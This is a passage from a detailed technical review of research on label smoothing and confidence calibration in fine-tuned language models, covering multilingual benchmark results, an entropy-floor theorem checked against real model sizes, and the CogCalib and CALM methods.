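| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu3Mixture | 0.440 → 0.441 | 0.073 → 0.038 | 1.363 → 1.489 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 0.439 → 0.438 | 0.071 → 0.032 | 1.345 → 1.521 |

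ECE again falls in all nine pairs, from an average of 0.151 to 0.078. Gemma2-2B again accounts for most of this drop. Without it, average ECE falls from 0.103 to 0.075, a reduction of only about a quarter. Changes in accuracy range from −0.2 to +0.7 points. Alpaca again benefits least; its average ECE falls from 0.199 to 0.153.

The English rows of the multilingual study use MMLU questions, so they allow a rough check on the earlier English study. Average ECE fell from 0.161 to 0.072, and every pair again improved, but individual results varied a good deal. With Mistral-7B and Tulu3Mixture, smoothing cut ECE from 0.096 to 0.028 in the English study and only from 0.110 to 0.095 in the multilingual one. The two studies had slightly different candidate learning rates, and the later one derived confidence from perplexities. Even so, the gap shows that one pair of runs is weak evidence for the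 size of the benefit.

The team use a Student's t-test to mark some differences as statistically significant, but they don't explain what they treat as repeated measurements. If these are the languages, the test is weaker evidence than it appears, because one tuned model answers the same questions in 42 translations, and an unusually good or bad training run affects all 42 results.

### Answer entropy

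The entropies must be in bits, because several figures in the table are above 1.386, the maximum for four options in nats. The base models averaged 1.75 bits, the models tuned without smoothing 1.27 and the smoothed models 1.50. So tuning concentrated probability on fewer options, and smoothing undid roughly half of that.

A model that fit the smoothed target perfectly would be nearly certain on such a test, but the measured rise in entropy shows that smoothing changes how a real model divides probability among the options. The rise is consistent with both explanations suggested earlier, smaller logits overall and training that stops early, and the averages aren't enough to distinguish them.

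The base Mistral-7B has the highest entropy in the table but a lower average accuracy than most of the tuned models, so higher entropy is not an improvement in itself. The entropy measures the spread of probability over four given options, not how varied the model's free-text answers would be.

### Yoruba and other individual languages

Huang and colleagues use Yoruba, a West African language, to show what happens in a language absent from the tuning data. In their reliability diagrams, tuning raises confidence without changing accuracy, and smoothing reduces the extra confidence. The underlying figures support this for Gemma2-2B. When the model was tuned on OpenHermes, its Yoruba ECE was 0.240 without smoothing and 0.065 with it, and accuracy barely changed (29.6% and 29.0%).

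Smoothing had almost no effect on the other two models in Yoruba. On OpenHermes, Mistral-7B went from 0.064 to 0.062 and Llama-3.1-8B got slightly worse, from 0.054 to 0.065. On Tulu3Mixture, both improved by less than 0.01. All the tuned models scored between 25% and 33% on these four-option questions, not far above guessing. The Yoruba example therefore shows that smoothing can stop a model from being confident on questions it can't answer, but it provides little evidence about the effect on questions the model can answer.

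The team describe the benefit as consistent across individual languages, but there are again exceptions, most of which involve Mistral-7B in the GlobalMMLU tables. Without smoothing, the model tuned on OpenHermes was already fairly well calibrated in Arabic, Bengali and Greek, and smoothing raised its ECE slightly in those languages (in Greek from 0.054 to 0.067), as the theory suggests.

For Mistral-7B on Alpaca, smoothing raised ECE from 0.144 to 0.204 in Amharic and from 0.196 to 0.231 in Czech. Answer entropy fell in both languages, so the smoothed model was more confident, the opposite of the intended effect. With only one run per setting, this could be random variation between training runs.

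### The MMLU-ProX averages

MMLU-ProX is a harder test, with about 12,000 questions in each of 29 languages and up to ten options per question. In the team's summary table, smoothing lowers ECE for every combination of model and tuning data, but the table is inconsistent with their separate results for each language.

The summary and the language tables conflict most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B tuned on OpenHermes. According to the summary, smoothing raised the model's average accuracy from 0.259 to 0.350, although it barely affects accuracy elsewhere. An average of 0.350 is impossible if the smoothed model's highest accuracy in any of the 29 languages is 0.282, in English. The language tables average 0.156 without smoothing and 0.202 with it. In total, 14 of the summary's 21 average accuracies are higher than the corresponding result in every language. The entropies also differ, with Gemma2-2B's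 base model averaging 1.361 in the summary and about 3.1 bits in the language tables. Huang and colleagues left the increase from 0.259 to 0.350 uncorrected in the version published in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The GlobalMMLU averages don't show this conflict, so it seems reasonable to keep them and use the individual language tables for MMLU-ProX. In these tables, smoothing still improves calibration overall. In English, average ECE over the nine pairs fell from 0.166 to 0.076. Eight pairs improved, and Mistral-7B tuned on OpenHermes stayed at 0.064. For Llama-3.1-8B tuned on OpenHermes, ECE averaged over all 29 languages fell from about 0.32 to 0.10. The summary shows almost no improvement for this pair (0.159 to 0.153), so the faulty averages do not always overstate the benefit of smoothing.

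Both sets of figures suggest that instruction tuning does not always make calibration worse. In the summary, base Mistral-7B has an ECE of 0.150, and tuning without smoothing on OpenHermes or Tulu3Mixture lowers it to about 0.13. In the language tables, however, Mistral-7B's English ECE is lower before tuning (0.022) than after (0.064 and 0.061). Base Llama-3.1-8B is badly calibrated in these tables. Its English ECE barely changes after tuning on Tulu3Mixture (0.238 to 0.239), while its Arabic ECE falls from 0.251 to 0.075.

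The language tables also show large accuracy gains for the Llama model. In English, smoothing raised its score from 17.7% to 23.8% after tuning on Alpaca and from 21.6% to 28.2% after tuning on OpenHermes. On the English part of GlobalMMLU, which has fewer options per question, the same four models scored between 61% and 63%, and smoothing changed accuracy by only 0.3 points in either direction. Scores near 20% are also not far above guessing among ten options, so the gains more likely come from how these models handle the longer list of options than from greater knowledge.

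### Smoothing rates above 0.1

Huang and colleagues warn that heavy smoothing can lower accuracy and that the rate needs proper tuning. The clearest support in their language tables, which include β = 0.2, comes from Mistral-7B tuned on Alpaca. Its accuracy on the English questions was 54.4% without smoothing, 55.1% at β = 0.1 and 46.9% at β = 0.2. It lost several points in the other languages too, for instance from 45.3% to 39.9% in German. A single tuned model produced all of the β = 0.2 answers, so the drops across languages are evidence of only one failed run.

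The other eight combinations show nothing so dramatic. Going from β = 0.1 to β = 0.2 changed their English accuracy by less than one point. Average ECE in English, including the failed run, went from 0.072 to 0.064. The models tuned on Tulu3Mixture gained the most from the higher rate:

| Model, tuned on Tulu3Mixture | ECE, β = 0.1 → 0.2 | Accuracy, β = 0.1 → 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.043 → 0.032 | 0.502 → 0.497 |
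| Mistral-7B | 0.095 → 0.058 | 0.574 → 0.566 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.599 → 0.594 |

Doubling the rate therefore improved calibration somewhat on this dataset but lowered accuracy by half a point to a point. On OpenHermes it made almost no difference. The usual rate of 0.1 looks like a sensible default, but these results do not show that it is the best one, and they come from one or two runs per setting at most.

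### The missing comparison with temperature scaling

Neither team's results table includes an unsmoothed model calibrated with temperature scaling. This is a serious gap because temperature scaling needs no retraining and did slightly better than smoothing in Müller and colleagues' tests. If it does as well here, there is little reason to alter the training loss just to improve calibration on multiple-choice questions.

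The figures in the English study suggest that either smoothing or temperature scaling could give better calibration. Gemma2-2B tuned on OpenHermes without smoothing has an accuracy of 54% on MMLU and 82% on ARC-Easy. If we assume for simplicity that it is overconfident throughout and that on each test its top option leads the other three by the same gap on every question, its average confidence is about 89% on MMLU and 95% on ARC-Easy. Dividing the logits by about 2.6 would then match confidence to accuracy on MMLU, but ARC-Easy would need a divisor of only about 1.5. A temperature fitted on MMLU would therefore leave the model underconfident on ARC-Easy, and one fitted on ARC-Easy would leave it overconfident on MMLU. The smoothed model has a low ECE on both tests (0.016 and 0.038) without being fitted to either.

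Real logit gaps vary from question to question, so these temperatures are only rough. But they suggest that smoothing might have the advantage of correcting confidence across several kinds of question at once. One could test this by fitting a single temperature on one exam and applying it to the others. The experiment should also include free-text answers, which neither team tested. It would help if another research group ran it, since the same three researchers took part in both studies.

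## Model size and vocabulary size

In Huang and colleagues' English study, the benefit of label smoothing shrank as the hidden size fell and as the vocabulary grew. Among three LLaMA 3 models tuned on the same data, the benefit grew with model size. The 8B model gained clearly, the 3B model gained less and the 1B model gained least.

Huang and colleagues explain the trend with a theorem. They argue that a small model with a large vocabulary cannot concentrate its probability enough to become overconfident, so smoothing has no overconfidence to correct. The trend may well be real, but the explanation fails when realistic numbers are used. It also fits poorly with the result for Gemma2-2B, which gained more than any other model despite its small hidden size and vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

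### What the comparison contains

The evidence on model size is a set of bar charts without printed values. The main results table omits the 1B and 3B models, so it does not give their accuracy either. According to the text, the benefit also fades in the "baseline model", which has not been tuned. This is hard to interpret, since smoothing acts only during training.

The conference slides chart several calibration errors in percentage points, with axis labels up to 6 for LLaMA3.2-1B, 9 for Gemma-2B (the first-generation Gemma model) and 30 for Gemma2-2B. The LLaMA3.2-1B labels are two points apart, so its tallest bar is probably between 6 and 8 points. For comparison, LLaMA3-8B had an RMS error of 8.0 points after tuning on Tulu3Mixture without smoothing. The 1B model therefore seems to have started with more than a negligible error, although the slides don't show whether it was overconfident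 or underconfident.

All three LLaMA models have the same vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so comparing them gives evidence only about model size. The evidence about vocabulary size comes mainly from one comparison between model families. Gemma-2B and LLaMA3.2-1B both have a hidden size of 2,048, but Gemma-2B has twice the vocabulary and improved less. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary size. But this one pair is weak evidence, because the models also come from different companies and differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture.

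On the closing slide, Huang and colleagues write that smoothing becomes less effective as vocabulary size *decreases*, the opposite of what they argue in the paper. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, cite the English study and write that the effectiveness of smoothing "may depend on model scale and vocabulary size". They tested smoothing only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their experiments do not provide a second test of the effect of model size.

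### From the length of the logits to a floor on entropy

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final internal vector h, which has D entries, by an output matrix C with one column per token. Lemma 4.1 limits how long the resulting list of V logits can be, treating it as a vector. Let σ_h be a limit on the size of any entry of h. The length of h is then at most σ_h√D. Let σ_C be the norm of C, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. It follows that

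length of the logit vector ≤ σ_C × σ_h × √D = ρ√D

where ρ is shorthand for σ_C × σ_h. This step is standard and correct.

Theorem 4.2 asks how concentrated a prediction can be if the logit vector has length L = ρ√D. The lowest entropy comes from raising one token as far as the length allows and giving all the others the same logit, just below zero. The gap between the top token and the rest is then almost exactly L. Each of the other tokens is e^(−L) times as probable as the top one, and there are V − 1 of them. If S = 1 + (V − 1)e^(−L), the top token has probability 1/S, and the entropy is

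floor = log S + L × (S − 1)/S

Huang and colleagues give the same result, but with L corrected by a few parts per million. The last line of their printed proof omits D in several places, but the theorem is correct.

The floor depends on how L compares with log V, which is 11.8 for LLaMA 3. When L is well below log V, the irrelevant tokens together outweigh the top one, and the floor is close to log V, the maximum possible entropy. The floor is practically zero when L is well above log V. Huang and colleagues summarise this as a floor that rises linearly with V and falls exponentially with √D. This describes the region where the floor is already low, but it can't hold everywhere because entropy never exceeds log V.

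They conclude that models with a small D and a large V lack the ability to concentrate their predictions. Smoothing only reduces overconfidence, so it cannot help such models. If this explanation were complete, smoothing should make their calibration worse, as it does for any underconfident model. But the small LLaMA models' calibration reportedly still improved, though by less.

### The floor for real model sizes

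Huang and colleagues plot how the floor changes with D and V but report no measured value of ρ for any model. The table below is a separate calculation from their formula, using the sizes of the five models and two assumed values of ρ. The last column shows the highest possible entropy for each vocabulary.

| Model | V | D | Floor, ρ = 0.1 (nats) | Floor, ρ = 0.25 (nats) | Maximum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
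| LLaMA3-8B | 128,256 | 4,096 | 11.7 | 0.24 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 128,256 | 3,072 | 11.8 | 1.6 | 11.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | 128,256 | 2,048 | 11.8 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 256,000 | 2,048 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 12.5 |

At ρ = 0.25, the theorem gives the pattern that Huang and colleagues want for the LLaMA models. The 8B model can give its top token a probability of 0.99, while the 1B model can't go above 0.39. But the pattern disappears if ρ is a little different. At ρ = 0.1, none of the five models can do much better than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. At ρ = 0.5, the floor is below 0.001 nats for all of them, and at ρ = 1 it is practically zero even for the smallest.

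For a smoothing rate of 0.1 and the LLaMA vocabulary, the smoothed target requires a logit gap of 14.0. A model with D = 2,048 can reach this gap if ρ is at least 0.31, and a model with D = 4,096 can reach it if ρ is at least 0.22. Neither model could match the target if ρ were below 0.22, and both could become more confident than the target if ρ were above 0.31. So if the two models have a similar ρ, the theorem separates them only when ρ is in the narrow range between about 0.22 and 0.31.

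Vocabulary size matters even less, because only its logarithm is compared with L. Doubling V raises log V by 0.69, which an increase in L of about the same amount can offset. At ρ = 1, increasing D from 2,048 to 2,111 would be enough.

### Measured values

No published experiment in this literature measures ρ as a whole, but other researchers have measured its two factors in similar models. All their figures suggest that ρ is far above the range in which the theorem matters.

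The norm σ_C is the largest singular value of the output matrix. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed the singular values for three models:

| Model | V | D | Largest singular value | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 256,000 | 2,304 | 409.66 | 107.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 151,936 | 1,536 | 135.43 | 22.88 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 201,088 | 2,880 | 21.76 | 11.44 |

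The largest singular value may overstate how much a model can sharpen its predictions, because part of it may come from a direction that raises or lowers all logits together. Such a shift leaves the softmax unchanged, so Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, removes this shared component before analysing the matrix. The largest singular value after removal is never below the original second largest, so the last column is a lower limit.

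The other factor, σ_h, must be at least as large as the typical entry of h. The models considered here end with RMSNorm, which rescales the internal vector so that the root mean square of its entries is 1, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports final-layer vectors with a length of around 140 for LLaMA-3.1-8B. These vectors have 4,096 entries, so the root mean square is about 140/√4,096 ≈ 2.2, and the largest entry must be at least that size.

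ρ is above 11 for all three of Miyashita's models, using the cautious second singular value and 1 as a rough lower limit for σ_h. For Gemma-2-2B to have ρ = 0.25, every entry of h would have to be smaller than about 0.002. Miyashita did not measure any LLaMA model, but with entries of h of 2.2 or more, LLaMA-3.1-8B could have a ρ below 0.31 only if its output matrix had a norm under 0.14. The smallest cautious value in the table is about 80 times 0.14.

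So the floor is almost certainly zero for practical purposes in every model that Huang and colleagues tuned. This doesn't prove that a model can reach certainty, because the theorem allows any logit vector of a given length, while a real model with D = 2,048 can produce only a small subset of these vectors. A small hidden size could therefore restrict predictions in a way that the theorem doesn't account for.

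Xu's experiments give a further reason to doubt that the overall length of the logit vector is the right quantity. Xu tested ten models, including Llama-3.1-8B and seven sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models. In each model, Xu altered the final internal vector along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least, and compared this with random alterations of equal size. Altering the vector along those directions moved the logits less than the random alterations did, as expected, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times more. All tokens count equally towards the length, and nearly all are implausible, whereas a prediction depends mostly on differences between a few leading candidates.

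### The theorem and multiple-choice confidence

Even if ρ were 0.25, the theorem would not rule out overconfidence in a small model on MMLU, because its floor applies to the whole vocabulary, while the test measures confidence over only the four answer letters.

The 1B model at ρ = 0.25 has a maximum logit length of 11.3 and an entropy floor of 7.8 nats. It can still be confident in A over B, C and D, because the other 128,252 tokens don't affect that comparison. If it sets the logit of A to 9.8, those of the other three letters to −3.3 and all others to zero, A has only 12% of the total probability. After rescaling over the four letters, the model's confidence in A is above 0.99999, because the logit of A is 13.1 higher than that of each other letter.

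A confidence of 0.9 would need a logit length of only 2.9, which a model with D = 2,048 can reach with ρ = 0.063. A weak model can be overconfident at a lower confidence than this. If it answers 30% of questions correctly, an average confidence of 50% gives a calibration error of at least 0.20, and this requires a logit gap of only 1.1 between the leading letter and the others.

### Gemma2-2B and its logit cap

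Gemma2-2B fits the explanation least well. Instruction tuning left it with an ECE of about 0.35 on MMLU, and smoothing removed most of that error. But its floor is at least as high as LLaMA3.2-1B's at every value of ρ in the calculation above, so under the explanation it should be no more capable of overconfidence than LLaMA3.2-1B.

Huang and colleagues credit the model's logit softcapping. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report, gives the formula for the final layer:

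capped logit = 30 × tanh(raw logit / 30)

Small logits pass through almost unchanged, and no logit can go beyond ±30. Huang and colleagues argue that this cap lowers the entropy floor by changing σ_h, which allows a small model to become overconfident.

The cap lowers confidence because the slope of its function is never above 1, so it can shrink the gap between two logits but can't widen it. If the leading answer letter has a raw logit of 40 and the other three have 36, the cap turns these into 26.1 and 25.0. The gap falls from 4 to 1.1, and confidence over the four letters falls from 0.95 to 0.50. The cap also shortens the logit vector, which raises the floor in Theorem 4.2. In the same passage, Huang and colleagues correctly explain that dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 raises the floor. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024), which applies the same function to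 the logits inside attention layers, describes capping as an adaptive form of temperature control. By Huang and colleagues' reasoning, a cap should therefore make Gemma2-2B less prone to overconfidence.

The cap affects Gemma-2 in practice. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses a linear approximation to predict how far changes to a model's internal vector can shift its choice between two labels. The median error was 28% for Gemma-2, against 2.1% to 5.6% for models without a cap. Removing the cap without changing the weights eliminated most of the difference. Gemma-2's logits must therefore often be large enough for the cap to compress them noticeably.

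The cap might still be involved indirectly. A model trained with a cap may learn larger raw logits to compensate, and Gemma-2-2B has by far the largest singular value in Miyashita's table. That would be an effect of the learned weights, which Huang and colleagues don't test. Their printed loss and the algorithm for their training kernel also contain no capping step. If they tuned Gemma-2-2B with exactly this loss, the model lost a cap that it had throughout pretraining, and the mismatch could have disturbed its calibration.

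The older Gemma-2B has the same vocabulary size as Gemma2-2B and nearly the same hidden size (2,048 against 2,304), but its chart axis stops at 9 points, while Gemma2-2B's goes to 30. Vocabulary and hidden size can hardly explain a difference that large. The cap is one of several other changes between the two generations. According to *Gemma 2*, the newer model is also deeper and learned from a larger model's output probabilities (distillation) instead of from recorded tokens alone. It scores 52.2% on MMLU before instruction tuning, compared with 42.3% for its predecessor.

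### Other explanations for the LLaMA trend

The trend across the three LLaMA models still needs an explanation. It rests on only three models from one family, whose hidden size, depth, parameter count and accuracy all rise together. The 1B and 3B models also belong to a later release than the 8B model. Each bar probably comes from a single training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

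Accuracy near the level of guessing looks like the most promising alternative. LLaMA3.2-1B is the weakest of the three and probably scores closest to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can't distinguish between the options will still rank one first, with a confidence slightly above 25%. If its average confidence is 32% and its accuracy is 27%, its calibration error is about 5 points. Smoothing could remove this error only by making the four logits almost equal.

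In the multilingual study, smoothing also did almost nothing for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in Yoruba, where all the tuned models scored not far above guessing. Both models have a hidden size of 4,096, so the benefit of smoothing can disappear even when the hidden size is not small. Low accuracy does not fully explain this, because smoothing helped Gemma2-2B a great deal on the same questions.

The learning rate is another possible explanation. Huang and colleagues chose it separately for each model from four values, the highest 40 times the lowest, and don't report which they used. A model trained at a higher rate moves further from its well-calibrated starting point and may become more overconfident. If LLaMA3.2-1B was trained at a low rate and Gemma2-2B at a high one, this could produce much of the pattern.

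The small LLaMA models also handle their output matrix differently. *D-SLR* (2026), a paper on compressing matrices, notes that Llama 3.2 1B uses the same 128,256 × 2,048 matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. This matrix holds about 21% of the model's parameters. The 8B model uses two separate matrices. When the matrix is shared, any update to the output weights also changes the input embeddings, which could alter how tuning affects confidence.

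Distillation might also matter, since a model trained on another model's probabilities has seen softer targets during pretraining. The 1B and 3B LLaMA models are widely described as partly distilled from larger ones, but Huang and colleagues do not discuss this. However, neither distillation nor a shared embedding table is enough to suppress the benefit of label smoothing, because Gemma2-2B has both and gained the most.

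### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The simplest check, which requires no training, is to record the lowest entropy among the tuned LLaMA3.2-1B's next-token predictions on ordinary text. If the model often gives one token a probability above 0.99, the supposed entropy floor of several nats doesn't exist. A reliability diagram for the same model on MMLU would show whether its remaining error is underconfidence, as Huang and colleagues' account requires.

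Researchers could use the Pythia models to separate the effect of hidden size from that of overall size. The seven that Xu studied range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 512 to 4,096 in hidden size. The models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters both have a hidden size of 2,048, so they should benefit about equally from smoothing if hidden size is what matters. The test would have to be easy enough for even the small models to score well above guessing. Qwen3 would make a good second family, because its 1.7B and 8B models share a large vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and have hidden sizes of 2,048 and 4,096.

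One could isolate the effect of vocabulary size by deleting from LLaMA3.2-1B's output every token that never occurs in the tuning data or the tests, then tuning the full and trimmed versions with and without smoothing. This might remove well over half of the vocabulary, while hidden size, pretraining and accuracy would stay practically the same. If a large vocabulary prevents smoothing from helping, the trimmed model should gain more from smoothing than the full one.

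Gemma2-2B could be tuned with and without the cap. Huang and colleagues would expect the uncapped model to be less overconfident and to gain less from smoothing, but their theorem, read correctly, supports neither prediction. All of these runs should use the same learning rates for smoothed and unsmoothed models and several random seeds, since the differences between the LLaMA models may be only a few points of calibration error.

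## Fine-tuning on question-answering data and on already aligned models

On general instruction data, Huang and colleagues found that a smoothing rate of 0.1 lowered calibration error and barely changed accuracy. Three other studies took models that already follow instructions, tuned them on 580 to 16,000 exam or trivia questions, and tested smoothing as one of several methods. Their results were much less consistent. Smoothing usually lowered calibration error, but temperature scaling did better on most of the models where it fit well. In one study, the smoothed models also lost considerable accuracy, and at least two of the four stopped giving usable free-text answers. That study smoothed far more heavily than usual, so these failures are weak evidence about a rate of 0.1.

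### Questions the model already knows

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, investigated which training examples make a tuned model overconfident. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, mostly with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Their training data included OpenBookQA (elementary science), ARC-Challenge (harder school science), Winogrande (choosing which of two words fits a sentence) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions).

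To find out what a model already knew, they asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt. They counted a question as known if the model's preferred answer was right every time, and as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, even when they sampled less likely answers. They dropped the questions in between and built six tuning sets of equal size from OpenBookQA, ranging from all unknown to all known questions.

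Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, and a share of one fifth was enough to harm it. The same happened on tests unlike the tuning data, in the other three models, and when the team trained all of Llama3-8B's weights. Accuracy on known questions stopped improving after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas both rose together on unknown questions.

This fits the ordinary loss, which always falls as confidence in the recorded answer rises. But part of the contrast comes from how the team sorted the questions. The model's top answer to an unknown question is wrong by definition, so training starts by lowering confidence in it. When the question is known, the top answer is already right, and training can only raise confidence in it. A model tuned only on questions it gets wrong would probably become less confident whatever role prior knowledge plays.

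Removing a quarter of the known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues therefore keep all the data and apply label smoothing only to the known questions. They call this method CogCalib.

### Smoothing below a loss threshold

Asking every question dozens of times is too slow during training, so CogCalib uses the loss instead. If the loss on the recorded answer is below a threshold, the question counts as known and the model trains on it with a smoothing penalty. Otherwise, the model trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy. CogCalib sets the threshold by regularly running the current model on a small sample of training questions, recording the loss and whether each answer is right, and picking the loss value that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

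Unknown questions get no smoothing because the model still has to learn from them and, on the evidence above, they don't cause the overconfidence. The smoothing rate is 0.1 for multiple-choice questions and 0.15 for free-text ones.

On the multiple-choice data, the threshold sorted about 99% of questions correctly. This high figure partly follows from the arithmetic, because a loss below 0.69 means the model gave the recorded answer more than half of the probability and therefore ranked it first. On two free-text datasets, HotpotQA and MedMCQA, the threshold sorted about 84% correctly.

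The published detection rates can be used to estimate how selective CogCalib is, because the overall success rate is an average of the rates for known and unknown questions, weighted by how common each kind is. By this estimate, about 92% of questions are known in ARC-Challenge and about 96% in OpenBookQA. These shares include questions learned during tuning, since "known" means that the current model gets the question right. On these datasets CogCalib is therefore close to ordinary label smoothing, as it exempts only one question in twelve or fewer. On the free-text data it exempts roughly 40% to 50% of questions.

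### Results with confidence near 90%

The table shows results for Llama3-8B after fine-tuning on each dataset. "Plain" means ordinary cross-entropy, and the temperature is chosen using a validation set of the same kind of question.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain → smoothed | ECE, plain | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.848 → 0.856 | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.025 |
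| ARC-Challenge | 0.814 → 0.816 | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.048 |
| Winogrande (small) | 0.780 → 0.801 | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.089 |
| Winogrande (medium) | 0.845 → 0.845 | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.041 |
| BoolQ | 0.901 → 0.902 | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.020 |

Selective smoothing cut average ECE from 0.145 to 0.045 without reducing accuracy. The other three models also improved on all five datasets. Wang and colleagues ran every experiment three times and report averages, so chance affects these figures less than most in this literature.

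The improvement carried over to other tests, though less fully. After tuning on OpenBookQA, smoothing lowered Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.135 to 0.024 on ARC-Easy, but only from 0.234 to 0.148 on the psychology questions in MMLU. The corresponding table for Mistral-7B is a copy of the one for Llama2-13B, and its OpenBookQA column disagrees with the Mistral-7B results elsewhere in the paper. The evidence on other tests therefore covers only three of the four models.

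A bigger reservation is how the team measured confidence. They used the highest probability the model gave to any first output token, apparently without rescaling over the answer options. In one of their temperature-scaling results, accuracy on OpenBookQA is 65.2% and ECE is 0.548. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 10%, which is below the 25% minimum possible after rescaling over four options.

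Without rescaling, label smoothing directly affects the measured confidence, because a model that fits the smoothed target gives the recorded answer a probability of about 0.9. The results closely match this. If Llama3-8B is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. This average is between 96% and nearly 100% after plain tuning. After smoothing, it is between 86% and 89% on the first four datasets, although accuracy varies from 80% to 86%. BoolQ has the lowest calibration error in the table, and its accuracy of 90% happens to be close to the smoothed target.

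A model that reported 90% confidence in every answer would have an average ECE of 0.057 on these five datasets, half that of temperature scaling and not much worse than smoothing. So smoothing may have done little more than move confidence to a level that suits tests on which models answer 80% to 90% of questions correctly. Accuracy is lower on the psychology questions, and most of the calibration error remains there after smoothing, which fits this reading.

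Temperature scaling also performed surprisingly poorly. A well-chosen temperature should bring average confidence close to accuracy on questions of the same kind, yet on OpenBookQA it left an ECE of 0.099, which suggests an average confidence of about 95% against an accuracy of 85%. Either the fitting stopped too early or the validation questions were easier than the test questions, so the comparison shows that smoothing beat a badly fitted temperature.

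### Smoothing every question

Wang and colleagues also tried smoothing all questions, as well as a random selection equal in size to the known part. They report that both versions lowered accuracy on the tuned tasks and that CogCalib did better on accuracy and calibration. They show these results only in charts, without printed values or any measure of spread. In a separate experiment, they tuned on 1,000 known or 1,000 unknown questions from MedMCQA. Smoothing the known questions barely changed accuracy on other tests, while smoothing the unknown ones consistently lowered it.

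This is the main evidence that uniform smoothing reduces accuracy on narrow data, but the result is hard to explain from the loss. The team's printed formula keeps the ordinary loss at full weight and adds a penalty with a weight of 0.11. Suppose the model gives the recorded answer to an unknown question a probability of 0.05. The ordinary loss pushes that answer's logit up with a strength of 0.95, and the penalty reduces this only to 0.944. The model should therefore learn almost as much from the question as it would without smoothing.

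A similar doubt applies to the team's test of a different threshold, which gave lower accuracy. The team attributes this to the threshold misclassifying a few more unknown questions as known. But ARC-Challenge has only 1,119 training questions, of which about 90 would count as unknown, and at the published rates the change affects three or four of them. It seems unlikely that smoothing so few extra questions does measurable harm. The MedMCQA experiment is more convincing because it separates the two kinds of question completely, but the team gives no figures, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

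### Preference-aligned models on matched questions

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained on preferences between answers, which often makes a model overconfident. They mainly wanted to test their own method, CALM, which adjusts the training loss to raise the entropy of predictions, and they compared it with label smoothing and other methods. In the matched setting, they trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, and tested on 2,000 others from the same mixture.

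| Model | Accuracy, original → smoothed | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.668 → 0.659 | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.447 → 0.427 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.597 → 0.621 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.598 → 0.535 | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.190 |

The original models' ECEs come from the team's comparison after Alpaca training. The original models have the same accuracies there, so they presumably answered the same questions. By these figures, smoothing improved the calibration of three of the four models. It slightly worsened that of Vicuna-7B, which had little overconfidence to correct. Temperature scaling did better on every model except OLMo-2-7B, and smoothing lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by six points.

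Jin and colleagues write that smoothing worsened Mistral-7B's calibration and that CALM improved calibration on all four models. The two statements can't both be true of ECE, because Mistral-7B's ECE was lower after smoothing (0.190) than after CALM (0.253). The original ECE of 0.335 suggests that smoothing improved calibration.

In the appendix's recipe, which is very different from the usual one, the team sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence and sets each question's smoothing rate to one minus the accuracy of its bin. In a bin where the model is right 40% of the time, the recorded answer gets a target of 0.4 and the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly. Averaged over all questions, this rate equals the model's error rate. If the training questions were as hard as the test questions, the average rate was about 0.33 for the Llama model, 0.40 for OLMo and Mistral, and 0.55 for Vicuna.

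This makes some sense if the remainder goes to the other three answer letters, because a model that fits the target then has exactly the confidence its past accuracy justifies. If the remainder goes to the whole vocabulary, rescaling over the four letters cancels the effect, and the model has learned to put a third or more of its probability on tokens that aren't answers. The paper doesn't specify which. The team also used one fixed learning rate for smoothing but tried six combinations of learning rates for CALM in this setting.

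### Comparisons with unsmoothed tuning

Comparing a smoothed model with an untouched one measures the combined effect of label smoothing and fine-tuning on exam questions. Jin and colleagues report no run of fine-tuning with the ordinary loss alone, but one of their other methods comes very close. It subtracts an entropy bonus from that loss, and in the setting with the same learning rate and number of epochs as smoothing, the bonus had a weight of 0.00001, too small to matter.

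Averaged over the four models, this nearly plain tuning gave an accuracy of 66.1% and an ECE of 0.242, while tuning with heavy smoothing gave 56.0% and 0.089. Heavy smoothing therefore prevented most of the overconfidence that tuning on these questions causes, but lowered accuracy by ten points. Before tuning, the models averaged 57.8% accuracy, so tuning with heavy smoothing did not make them more accurate.

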